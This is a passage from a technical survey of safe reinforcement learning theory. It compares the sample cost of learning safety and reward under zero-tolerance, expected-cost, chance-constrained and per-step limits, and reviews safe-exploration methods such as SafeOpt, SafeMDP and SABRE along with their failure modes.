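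The zero-tolerance rule is a limiting case of the same test. As m grows towards μ, the hypothesis "at most μ − m" becomes "never causes damage". A single damaging event then adds an unlimited amount to the score and pushes it past any threshold, however small α is. Castellano and colleagues prove this in a proposition meant to unite their two settings. The proposition also shows that the advantage comes from allowing no risk at all, because the question is yes-or-no at both ends of the range, but one damaging event settles it only when the tolerance is zero.

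Allowing risk also means that the learner may delete safe arms. The zero-tolerance rule never does this, but the test deletes each arm that is safe by the full margin with a probability of up to α. With α = 0.05, it may delete 50 of 1,000 such arms. Lowering α to 0.001 raises the bound for m = 0.05 from 146 pulls to 335. The test has no such guarantee for arms with damage probabilities between μ − m and μ. With a limit of 0.1 and a margin of 0.05, the score drifts upwards for any arm with a damage probability above about 7.2%, so the learner eventually deletes an arm at 8% although the limit permits it. A narrower margin would keep that arm but would take more pulls.

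A rule that allows a fixed number of damaging events per run still depends only on which outcomes are possible (the support), so safety remains easier to learn than value. Safety becomes harder to learn when the rule sets a limit above zero on the probability or average amount of damage.

### Limits on expected cost

In an MDP with a budget for expected cost, the learner has to find a policy that earns nearly the most reward among those that stay within the budget. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions of this task. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the budget by the same small amount ε that it may fall short in reward. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the budget at all. For a learner with a generative model, the necessary and sufficient numbers of samples, up to logarithmic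 factors, are

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

The relaxed formula is the same as the formula for learning without a constraint. The strict formula contains ζ, the Slater constant, which is the largest safety margin any policy achieves. If the budget is 3 and the lowest expected cost of any policy is 2, then ζ = 1.

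The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues shows why a soft budget adds nothing to the amount of data needed. It samples every state-action pair equally often and builds an estimated MDP. In each round, it solves an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original reward minus a weight times the cost. It raises the weight if the resulting policy exceeds the budget and lowers it if the policy stays under. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of the policies it has found. Every round uses the same samples, and the weights come from a finite grid, so one batch of data can be accurate enough for all the policies it might produce.

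Strict feasibility requires more samples because the estimates contain errors. To be sure that the true cost is within the budget, the learner has to aim for a budget smaller by some amount Δ, which must be at least as large as the estimation error. One way to meet the smaller budget is to take the best policy and, with probability Δ/ζ, replace it for the whole run with the most careful one. This lowers the value by at most Δ/ζ times the range of possible values, which is 1/(1 − γ). To keep the loss below ε, Δ can be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ. Estimating costs to that accuracy takes 1/((1 − γ)³Δ²) samples per pair, which gives the strict formula. The matching lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues shows that no other method can do substantially better.

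The strict formula is 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times the relaxed one, where (1 − γ)ζ is the margin as a fraction of the whole range. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, relaxed feasibility takes 100,000 samples per pair. Strict feasibility takes 10 million if ζ is 1, a tenth of the range, and a billion if ζ is 0.1. So when the limit must be met exactly and is not zero, learning the best safe policy takes more samples than learning the best policy.

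Finding some policy that stays within the budget can still take few samples. It is an ordinary learning problem with low cost in place of reward, and an error of about ζ is acceptable, so it takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples per state-action pair. With ζ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 1,000, a hundredth of the number needed to learn values to within 0.1. When the learner does not know ζ, Vaswani and colleagues use the same number of samples to estimate it to within a factor of two. Finding a policy that also earns a high reward takes more samples, because the most rewarding policy usually uses the whole budget and leaves no room for error.

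#### Without a generative model

These results do not depend on the learner being able to sample any state at will. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that has to reach states by acting, in episodes of H steps. It needs about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes (relaxed)} \qquad\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{episodes (strict)}$$

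The relaxed figure equals the known minimum for learning without constraints. The strict figure corresponds to the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). The algorithm overestimates the reward and underestimates the cost of rarely tried actions, so it explores them. When the final policy must satisfy the constraint exactly, the algorithm shrinks the budget to make up for underestimating costs.

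Neither guarantee ensures that the learner stays within its budget throughout learning. Liu and colleagues bound the total amount by which the learner exceeds the budget across all episodes, and they allow an episode under budget to offset one over budget. A learner that must never exceed its budget while exploring needs other methods and more prior knowledge.

#### Long-run averages and several limits

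Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same split when rewards and costs are long-run averages, with a relaxed bound of SA(B + H)/ε² and a strict bound of SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²). H is an upper bound on how much a policy's starting state can affect its total reward or cost, and B is an upper bound on the average time before a policy settles into states that it keeps revisiting. They prove that the extra factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable, although for the part that involves B they prove it only for learners that sample every state-action pair equally often. The learner has to know B and H in advance, the kind of outside knowledge that undiscounted objectives require.

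Additional limits further raise the known upper bounds on the number of samples needed. For d separate budgets, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives upper bounds that grow in proportion to d under relaxed feasibility and to d³ under strict feasibility. With ten budgets, those factors are 10 and 1,000, though a better method may need fewer samples. Under zero tolerance, a designer can merge ten kinds of damage into one signal that equals 1 whenever any of them occurs, and the deletion rule stays the same.

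### Limits on the probability of a bad run

For chance constraints, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. A run is bad if its total discounted cost exceeds a threshold, and the probability of a bad run must stay below a limit. With a generative model, the number of samples is

$$SA\left[\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,m^2}\right]$$

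The returned policy must keep the probability of a bad run within the limit, with no slack. Its reward must be within ε of the reward of the best policy whose probability of a bad run is at least m below the limit. The first term is the usual one for learning values, and the second comes from the safety requirement.

The safety term depends less on the horizon than the value term does because a probability is at most 1, while the reward of a run can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). After n samples of each pair, the estimated and true probabilities on each step differ by about 1/n, measured by the same kind of divergence that appears in the sequential test. Only about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so the difference between estimated and true runs adds up to about 1/((1 − γ)n). The probability of any event, including a bad run, can then be wrong by about the square root of that. Setting this error equal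 to m gives about 1/((1 − γ)m²) samples of each pair. The same error in the probabilities can shift the expected reward by 1/(1 − γ) times as much, and squaring this factor adds the two extra powers of 1/(1 − γ) to the value term.

| Discount factor γ | Value tolerance ε | Safety margin m | Value term per pair | Safety term per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
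| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1 million |

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the term for safety is a hundredth of the term for value because the two tolerances are not equally strict. Values then range from 0 to 100, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of one percent of the range, while m = 0.01 is one percent. If both tolerances are one percent of the range, the two terms are equal for every γ, and learning a probability of damage is as hard as learning a value.

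The lower bound for the safety term uses MDPs in which every reward is zero, so the difficulty cannot come from the search for reward. In each state, one action is slightly less likely than the others to lead to failure, by an amount proportional to m(1 − γ) on a single step. A policy meets the limit only if it picks this action most of the time, so the learner again has to tell very similar frequencies apart.

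Checking a finished policy also takes many runs. For a learner without a model, the paper describes a test that needs about 74,000 fresh runs at m = 0.01 and 95% confidence. The test rejects a policy unless its observed rate of bad runs is at least m/2 below the limit.

The upper bound assumes that each action has only a limited number of possible next states and that the learner knows this number, though not which states they are. The learner puts a region around each set of estimated probabilities, wide enough that it should contain the true ones, and the region has to be wider if more next states are possible. If every state could follow every other, this argument would again give a bound that grew with the number of states.

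The bound also assumes that the learner has a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy among those that the estimates certify as safe. It therefore counts samples but not computing time, which can be very long. The paper proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even when the learner knows every transition and none is random, because such a planner could solve the knapsack problem. At each step, the policy takes or skips an item. Taking it adds a reward and a cost, and the total cost must not exceed the budget. This budget makes the problem hard. The permitted probability of exceeding it plays no part, since each policy in the construction exceeds it with probability zero or one. With a plain damage signal and zero tolerance, there is no budget to divide, and planning is a search through a graph.

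The usual way around these difficulties is to limit the expected cost. If a run is bad when its cost exceeds d, and the expected cost is at most δd, then Markov's inequality guarantees that the probability of a bad run is at most δ. But this approach is conservative. In a simulated electricity network with a battery, policies were allowed at most a 15% chance of too much overload. The chance-constrained method found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples per pair, and picked the best one in all 60 with 5,000. The method that limited expected cost found no acceptable policy with up to 10,000 samples per pair. Even with the true probabilities, its best policy earned less, though only by about 0.2%.

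### Limits on every step

Limits on whole runs mix the effects of many actions, whereas Zuo and colleagues judge each action separately, by its own average cost and by where it may lead. Their condition on cost allows some risk, because a safe action may have any average cost up to a threshold τ. Their condition on next states tolerates nothing, because one possible state without a safe action is enough to make an action unsafe. Their measure of how hard an unsafe action is to identify has a part for each condition:

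$$\kappa_h(s,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\left(c_h(s,a)-\tau\right)^2} & \text{if } c_h(s,a)>\tau\\[2ex] \displaystyle\min_{s'\ \text{bad}}\ \frac{\kappa_{h+1}(s')}{P_h(s'\mid s,a)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here h is the step of the episode, c is the average cost and P is the probability of moving to s′. A state s′ is bad if every action in it is unsafe, and its κ is the sum of the κ values of its actions, because the learner has to rule out all of them. The formula takes the minimum because the learner can rely on the bad next state that is easiest to identify. The safety identification complexity of the whole MDP is the sum of κ over the unsafe actions in all states that a safe policy can reach.

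The formula shows two reasons why learning which actions are safe can take many samples. The first is a small gap between cost and threshold, which contributes the inverse square of the gap, as in the sequential test, because the learner has to measure an average. The second is a rare transition, which contributes a factor of 1/P, as under zero tolerance, because the learner only has to see it happen. For example, if an action leads with probability 0.1 to a bad state whose two actions each exceed the threshold by 0.2, the state has κ = 25 + 25 = 50 and the action has κ = 50/0.1 = 500.

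The lower bound comes from comparing two nearly identical MDPs. A certain action in the bad state has an average cost slightly above τ in the first and slightly below τ in the second. The bad state therefore has a safe action in the second MDP, which makes the earlier action safe too. To delete the earlier action in the first MDP but keep it in the second, a learner needs on the order of 1/gap² observations of that cost, and only a fraction P of its tries produce one. The constant in the bound is small. For κ = 1,000 and a 5% error rate, the bound requires only about 72 tries, so it is more useful for confirming how the number of tries grows than for predicting the number itself.

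Zuo and colleagues tested the formula in a two-step MDP. The safe first action leads to a total reward of 0.4 and the unsafe one to 0.5, but with probability p the unsafe action leads to a state where both actions exceed the cost threshold. Every safe policy has a deterministic reward. The table shows averages over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each.

| Probability p of the bad state | Cost gap in the bad state | Tries of the unsafe action | Visits to the bad state | Total excess cost |
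|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 117 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 932 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 127 | 26.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1,057 | 214.1 | 21.4 |

Making the bad state eight times rarer multiplied the number of tries by eight but did not increase the harm, because the learner still needed the same number of visits to that state to judge it. Making the gap three times smaller multiplied the number of tries by 8.3, close to the predicted nine, and did increase the harm. Each visit exceeded the threshold by less, but the number of visits grew faster than the excess per visit shrank.

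The absolute numbers are better than the theory guarantees because Zuo and colleagues shrank the confidence margins on costs to 17% of the width their proof requires. When the gap is 0.2, the learner would need roughly 2,000 visits to the bad state at full width, instead of about 50. With p = 0.2, those visits would take nearly all of the 10,000 episodes.

Zuo and colleagues also tested how much the learner gains by tracing danger back from later states to the actions that lead to them. In an MDP with five steps, they compared their algorithm with a version that judges each action only by its own cost. Once it was clear from the data that a later state had no safe action, the full algorithm never again entered the branch leading to that state, while the reduced version entered it about 9,900 more times.

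### Limits can make rewards easier or harder to learn

The cost of learning safety is only part of the comparison, because a limit also changes the reward problem that remains. A ban on unsafe actions can remove random branches, and Zuo and colleagues bound how much randomness remains. For any safe policy, the variance that comes from random transitions is at most

$$\tfrac14\,(\text{spread})^2 \times (\text{number of random steps})$$

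The spread is the largest difference in expected future reward between states that a single action of the policy can lead to. The number of random steps is the most that any safe path can contain.

Suppose one action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, a gamble with variance 1/4, and another always leads to the state worth 1. If the state worth 0 has no safe action, the gamble is unsafe, and the learner no longer has to average over its outcomes. But if the costs instead put the certain action over the threshold but not the gamble, the learner has to gamble, even though the transitions and rewards are the same. Zuo and colleagues build chains of such choices in which the costs alone determine how much randomness is left. Whether a cost limit makes rewards easier or harder to learn therefore depends on which actions it removes.

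The experiments show that a learner can exploit low randomness, but they do not directly show that limits speed up learning, because they compare algorithms under the same limits. One test used eight randomly generated 5-by-5 grids to compare an algorithm that adapts to the observed variance with an earlier one that excludes unsafe actions in the same way. The adaptive algorithm had 45% less regret, not counting gains from breaking the limit, and 8% less excess cost. In the small MDP designed to isolate the effect of random transitions, adapting to their variance avoided only about one wrong choice in 10,000 episodes.

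## Exploring outwards from actions known to be safe

A learner can find unsafe actions by trying them only if the resulting damage is acceptable. Castellano and colleagues' robot could hit simulated walls without doing any real damage, but a doctor cannot harm patients to learn which treatments are harmful. In cases like the doctor's, the learner has to work out which actions are safe without ever taking an unsafe one.

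A yes-or-no damage signal cannot guide exploration outwards from safe actions, because it equals 0 after every safe action, however dangerous the untried actions are. The learner needs a known safe action to start from and some reason to think that results from one action apply to another. Most methods also assume that the learner can measure safety as a number that gets worse as danger approaches, so that it can turn back before an accident.

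### Certifying one step at a time

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt for bandit problems, in which actions don't change the state. One of their tests used data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, a treatment that can help injured patients recover but can also cause pain. The learner starts with a seed set of settings that the designers know to be safe. It also knows a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the safety measurement can change from one setting to another. If the measurement at setting x is at least ℓ(x), then at setting x′ it is at least ℓ(x) minus L times the distance between them. The learner may therefore try x′ if

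$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

where h is the lowest acceptable measurement.

Suppose a patient's comfort score must not fall below 50, and the doctor knows that a current of 4 milliamps (mA) is safe. The true score is 60 at 4 mA and falls by 3 points for each extra milliamp, so the real limit is 7.33 mA. The learner is not given this information, but it is given that the score never changes by more than L = 5 points per milliamp. Repeated readings at each setting give a lower bound 1 point below the true score.

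| Current tried (mA) | True score | Learner's lower bound | Highest current it can certify (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 5.80 |
| 5.80 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 6.52 |
| 6.52 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 6.81 |
| 6.81 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 6.92 |

At 4 mA the learner has 9 points to spare, and 9/5 = 1.8, so it can certify currents up to 5.8 mA as safe. The steps shrink as the spare points run out, and the learner approaches 7 mA but never passes it. To get closer to 7.33 mA, it would need more readings to reduce the 1-point error.

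SafeOpt builds its lower bounds with a Gaussian process fitted to all the readings so far. It measures only at certified settings, choosing the most uncertain of those that might extend the certified set or turn out to be the best. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting within ε of the best it can reach safely. The number of readings this takes is proportional to 1/ε², apart from factors that usually grow slowly.

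The 1/ε² factor comes from averaging noisy readings, as it does when estimating action values. A learner that is not allowed to fail has to estimate a quantity, because it can't find out from a single accident that an action is unsafe. This makes learning about safety much more like learning about reward.

### Keeping a way back

In an MDP, an action that is harmless in itself can take the learner to a state it cannot leave. Moldovan and Abbeel gave an early formulation of this problem in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Most exploration algorithms assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity, but a robot at an earthquake site can get stuck in rubble. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the learner to always keep a way back. They propose two other safety rules, one that keeps the expected reward above a minimum and one that keeps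 the learner inside a set of states that an expert has listed.

They tested the return rule on a grid of cells with heights from 1 to 5. The learner can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring cells. Under the return rule, it may take a step only if the heights it has already seen guarantee a route back. R-max, a standard explorer that heads for unknown places because it assumes they are rewarding, got trapped. The explorer with the return rule mapped the whole region it could leave again. It needed no similarity assumption for neighbouring cells because it could see a cliff before stepping off it.

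Finding the best exploration policy under such a rule is NP-hard in general, though it is tractable if the transition probabilities are known. Moldovan and Abbeel use an approximation that takes no more computation than ordinary planning.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the return rule with SafeOpt's way of certifying new settings. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where every action leads, and the transitions are not random, but it does not know which states are safe. It adds a state to its set only if the state passes three tests:

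- The safety measurements at states already in the set imply that the new state is safe.
- One action leads there from the set.
- A path leads back to the set through certified states.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP visits no unsafe state and finds every state that passes these tests, up to the accuracy of its measurements.

The experimenters tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, using a real height map of a 120-by-70-metre area. The rover could be damaged on slopes steeper than 30°, so they set the limit at 25°, a climb of about 47 centimetres per one-metre cell. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Within 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return rule soon got stuck. A version that kept the return rule but ignored slopes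 crossed the crater's edge and then attempted an unsafe move. A third version was safe but explored only a small area, because it measured wherever it was most uncertain instead of where a measurement could extend the safe set.

The rover experiments used the usual shortcut of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate instead of the confidence bounds from the proof. The proof's bounds are so wide that exploration would have been very cautious. The experimenters also had to tune the Gaussian process to the terrain.

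### No violations, at a price in reward

SafeMDP maps the safe region without trying to collect reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) has the learner do both at once and measures how much reward it loses by staying safe. Each action has a cost that must stay below a limit τ at every step. The cost is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, but the learner does not know the weights. Each noisy cost reading narrows down the weights, so the learner can use the linear formula to estimate the cost of other actions with the same features, much as SafeMDP uses the Lipschitz constant to generalize.

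In every state, the learner knows one safe action and its cost. It takes another action only if its cost would be within the limit for every set of weights that fits the data. With high probability it never exceeds the limit. Its regret over T steps is at most about

$$\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2H}{m}+1$$

where H is the number of steps per episode and m is the safety margin, the distance between the cost of the known safe action and the limit. Without the constraint, κ would be 1. With H = 10 and m = 0.1, κ is 201, which makes the bound about a hundred times larger. The learner pays this price because the set of actions it can certify starts out smaller than the set of safe actions. To grow the set, it has to spend more of its time on uncertain actions than an unconstrained learner would.

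The learner must also be able to approach new actions gradually. Suppose two safe actions have no features in common and the learner knows only that the first is safe. Repeating the first teaches it nothing about the second, so it never tries the second, even if the second has a far higher reward. Amani and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the learner can take any blend of the known safe action and another one, such as a slightly sharper turn of the wheel.

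They also offer a version that chooses between actions at random instead of blending them, but it limits only the average cost of each step. If the known action costs 0.1, the limit is 0.5 and an untried action could cost up to 1, the learner may take the untried action 44% of the time. It can then take actions that cost twice the limit, which would be unacceptable if one of them could destroy the robot.

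#### When states can be unsafe too

In the model of Amani and colleagues, only actions can be unsafe, and every state has a safe action. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, allow unsafe states as well, so the learner also has to avoid actions that lead to danger later. It starts with a policy that the designers know to be safe, and they also know the costs along the policy's possible paths. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode. An action counts as safe only if its own cost is certainly within the limit and every state it can lead to next has a safe action.

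To explore outwards from actions known to be safe, the learner needs to know the support of every action, meaning which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities. Strict shields need the same knowledge, and Shi and colleagues argue, for the same reasons, that no safe algorithm can do well without it.

With this knowledge, the learner respects the limit on every step with high probability, and its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Shi and colleagues also prove a minimum price. Any safe algorithm must, on some problems, have a regret of at least

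$$\frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}$$

Here Δ_c is the safety margin of the starting policy, minus an allowance for how much costs can vary between an action's possible next states. With H = 10, the minimum is about 42 if Δ_c = 0.1 and about 4,200 if Δ_c = 0.01. Since an episode's reward is at most 10, the second figure is at least 417 episodes' worth of reward. This part of the regret does not grow with time, so it matters little to a learner that runs for millions of episodes, but it does matter to one with a few hundred patients. A starting policy close to the limit is therefore a poor place to explore from, even if it is safe.

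### Asking for verdicts instead of measuring

People can often tell whether an action is safe without being able to put a number on its safety. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that learns from such judgments. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that should not fall down the stairs or run over electrical cords. Between episodes, the robot can ask its owner about any action in any state it has seen, and the owner answers "safe" or "unsafe". The robot can ask about an action without taking it, so it can learn that the action is dangerous without being damaged.

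SABRE also needs a policy that is safe everywhere, such as not moving, and a class of candidate safety functions. Each function labels every state-action pair as safe or unsafe, and one of the functions must be correct.

Suppose the robot can safely drive slowly anywhere, but can drive fast only if it is more than some unknown distance from the stairs. Each possible distance is one candidate. If the owner has answered "safe" at 80 centimetres and "unsafe" at 20, the candidates between 20 and 80 are still possible. Driving fast at 90 centimetres is safe under all of them, so the robot may do it there. At 50 centimetres it is safe under only some of them, so the robot drives slowly and asks later. If the owner answers "safe", only the candidates between 20 and 50 centimetres remain.

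SABRE seeks out disputed states, because a robot that pursued reward and asked whenever it met one might take very long to reach the states that matter. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an artificial reward for reaching disputed states, using only policies that are safe according to every remaining candidate. It then asks about the disputed actions in the states it has seen, discards the candidates inconsistent with the answers, and repeats. Once a safe policy would have only a small probability of meeting a disputed state, SABRE switches to the real reward. It waits until then because disputed states can reduce its reward by up to that probability times the length of the episode.

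The robot acts only where the candidates agree, so it is certain never to take an unsafe action. With high probability, its final policy is also within ε of the best safe one.

#### Few questions, many episodes

Leaving out logarithms and factors that describe the environment and the class of candidates, Bennett and colleagues show that SABRE needs on the order of H⁴/ε episodes to settle the disputes, plus those the ordinary learning algorithm needs. SABRE needs only about H²·log(1/ε) questions per action.

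| Tolerance ε, with H = 10 | Episodes to settle disputes | Questions per action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 million | 460 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 920 |

The cleaning robot needs far fewer questions than visits. Each answer removes, on average, a fixed share of the disputed range, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision. But if only 1 centimetre of a 10-metre room is still in dispute, a robot at a random position will be in that strip on about one visit in 1,000, so it needs many visits to find one state worth asking about.

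The small number of questions supports the view that safety is easier to learn, but only in the narrow sense that a robot with a truthful judge and a class that contains the right answer needs few verdicts. Reaching the states to ask about takes much more experience. For an MDP with a finite table of states, Bennett and colleagues combine SABRE with a standard algorithm that needs about H³S³A/ε² episodes to learn the reward alone. With safety included, their bound is about H⁸S⁴A/ε² episodes, times factors for the class of candidates. These are upper bounds, and a better analysis might bring them closer, but they give no reason to think that learning safety takes less experience than learning reward. The method also relies heavily on the owner, who has to foresee delayed danger because the robot never sees the damage.

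A small experiment used a simulated task with 4 actions, episodes of 5 steps and 21 hidden states. The learner could take a path with high reward, where it learned about safety slowly, or one with low reward, where it learned quickly. In 7,000 episodes, SABRE first took the path where it learned more quickly and then found a nearly optimal policy. It asked about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met and took no unsafe actions. A standard algorithm that ignored safety reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. The class of candidates contained the correct function in this task.

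### Staying safe in every plausible model

For robots with continuous states, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to whole models of how the robot moves. The learner draws many random models from a Gaussian process that represents its prior knowledge. As data come in, it corrects any model predictions that fall outside the confidence bounds. In each episode, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the expected cost below the limit by a small margin in every sampled model. With enough models, one is probably close to the truth, in which case the real expected cost is also within the limit.

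The policy must also pass through states where the predictions are uncertain enough to teach the learner something. Exploration ends when no safe policy passes through such states. The paper proves that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that, with high probability, every episode stays within the safety limit. The designers must supply a prior model, a bound B on how far that model can be from the truth, and at least one policy that is safe for every model within that bound.

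The number of models the proof requires rises steeply with B. For a system with two state variables and 95% confidence, it is at least 160 if B = 2 and at least 27 million if B = 4. Far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not apply with so few.

In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the limit on both tasks. The researchers also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a pile of tyres. For this test they replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. After a warm-up on recorded drives, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed safe in all three runs, but someone had to put it back at the start after each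 episode.

### When the similarity assumption is wrong

All these methods can fail if nearby actions are less alike than the designers assumed. In the stimulation example, suppose the designers had set L to 2 points per milliamp instead of 5, when the true slope is 3. With 9 points to spare at 4 mA, the learner would certify currents up to 8.5 mA as safe, where the true score is 46.5. It could harm the patient on its first step, and its readings at 4 mA would not have revealed the error.

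*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured how often SafeOpt fails in this way. The confidence bounds in SafeOpt's proof depend on the RKHS norm, which describes how sharply the unknown function can vary. Programmers usually skip the norm and use a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, as SafeMDP's rover did. The paper generated an artificial function with a norm of 10 and ran each version 10,000 times.

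| Version of SafeOpt | Runs with an unsafe action, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Usual shortcut, two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Proper bounds, norm set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Proper bounds, true norm of 10 | 0 |

The designers had asked for at most a 1% chance of failure in the last two versions. With the norm set to a quarter of its true value, the actual failure rate was 13%.

Setting the norm very high doesn't solve the problem, because the bounds may then be so wide that the learner cannot certify any new action as safe. A high Lipschitz constant can have the same effect if the learner has only a few settings to choose from. In the stimulation example with settings every 0.5 mA, a learner with L = 5 gets as far as 6.5 mA, but one with L = 10 stops at 5.5 mA. The learner also cannot run trials first to estimate the right value, because those trials would already have to be safe.

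The paper therefore proposes to certify settings using only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement error. People must supply these too, but engineers can interpret them because they often know how fast a quantity can change and how accurate a sensor is. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure in practice the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on a known bound on the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Its algorithm instead uses data to find a value that is probably above the true norm, and has its own safety proof. But a reading at one setting cannot rule out a sudden drop at another, so any such estimate still depends on an assumption about untried settings.

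SABRE's candidates can also all be wrong, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. Suppose every candidate classifies actions by the distance from the stairs, and there is an electrical cord in the middle of the room. They all label driving there as safe, so the robot drives over the cord without asking. Allowing more questions would not help, because the robot asks only about actions that the candidates label differently.

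### What lies outside the reachable region

Even if every assumption is correct, these learners can never certify some safe actions. Suppose the patient's comfort score falls below 50 at 7.33 mA but rises above it again at 9 mA, where the treatment works best. To certify 9 mA from a lower current, the learner would need enough spare points to cover the distance at the maximum slope. That margin would also make every current in between safe, but those between 7.33 and 9 mA are unsafe. SafeOpt can therefore never cross the gap, however many readings it takes. Sui and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same knowledge and measurement accuracy could certify more, so they compare SafeOpt only with the best setting in the reachable region.

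The other methods have similar limits. SafeMDP never enters a crater that it cannot leave, even if the crater floor is safe. The sampling-based method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy only among those it can reach from a starting policy by gradual changes, with every policy on the way being safe. None of the guarantees bounds how much reward the agent may miss because of these limits.

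Castellano and colleagues' learner has the opposite weakness, because it treats every action as safe until it causes damage. It would eventually try 9 mA and keep it, but only after hurting the patient at some of the currents in between. A learner that explores outwards assumes an action is unsafe until it has evidence that it is safe, so the actions it hasn't certified may be safe or dangerous. Without someone to ask, it can find out which of them are dangerous only by trying them, which is the risk it was designed to avoid.

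## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking a mentor

Learners that explore outwards from safe actions must be able to predict the results of an action from those of similar ones. If actions are unrelated and the first failure ends learning, the learner can neither predict danger nor learn from it. Researchers call a state or action a trap if its bad consequences cannot be undone.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two environments. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 on every step, while action b moves the learner permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. In the second, a and b swap roles. If the learner's first action is a with probability x, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − x in the first environment and x in the second, so in one of them its risk is at least one half. The learner could identify its environment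 after a single step, but that step might trap it.

The mirror-image MDPs of Yang and colleagues look similar to Kosoy's example, but they are hard because informative events are rare, and a generative model does not help. In Kosoy's example, informative events are not rare. A learner with a generative model would need one sample, and a learner that could restart would need at most one failure.

Most theory avoids the problem by assumption. Some work assumes that the learner can always return to where it was, and some resets the learner after each episode. A third approach judges the learner only from its present position, so a learner in a trap counts as successful if it does as well as possible from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter. The bound on exposure that Castellano and colleagues prove also requires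 the learner to survive the first damage from each unsafe action.

### Why optimism fails

Most exploration algorithms are optimistic. They assume that a rarely tried action is as good as the data allow, so they try it. If the assumption is wrong, the learner gets less reward than it expected and corrects its estimate. Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that this works only if later gains can make up for early mistakes. One step into a trap can lose the learner all the reward it would have received afterwards.

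An optimistic learner also makes many first tries. If one untried action in 100 is a trap, the learner's chance of surviving 300 first tries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A learner that treated every untried action as a trap would survive but learn nothing.

One compromise is to be optimistic when finding out would do little harm and pessimistic otherwise. For example, it makes sense to try an unfamiliar restaurant, but not a wild mushroom that might be poisonous. Exploring outwards from safe actions follows this rule, but the learner must already know which mistakes do little harm. The rule doesn't help in Kosoy's two environments, because the learner has to take one of two actions and either could be the trap.

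### An agent that has to try everything

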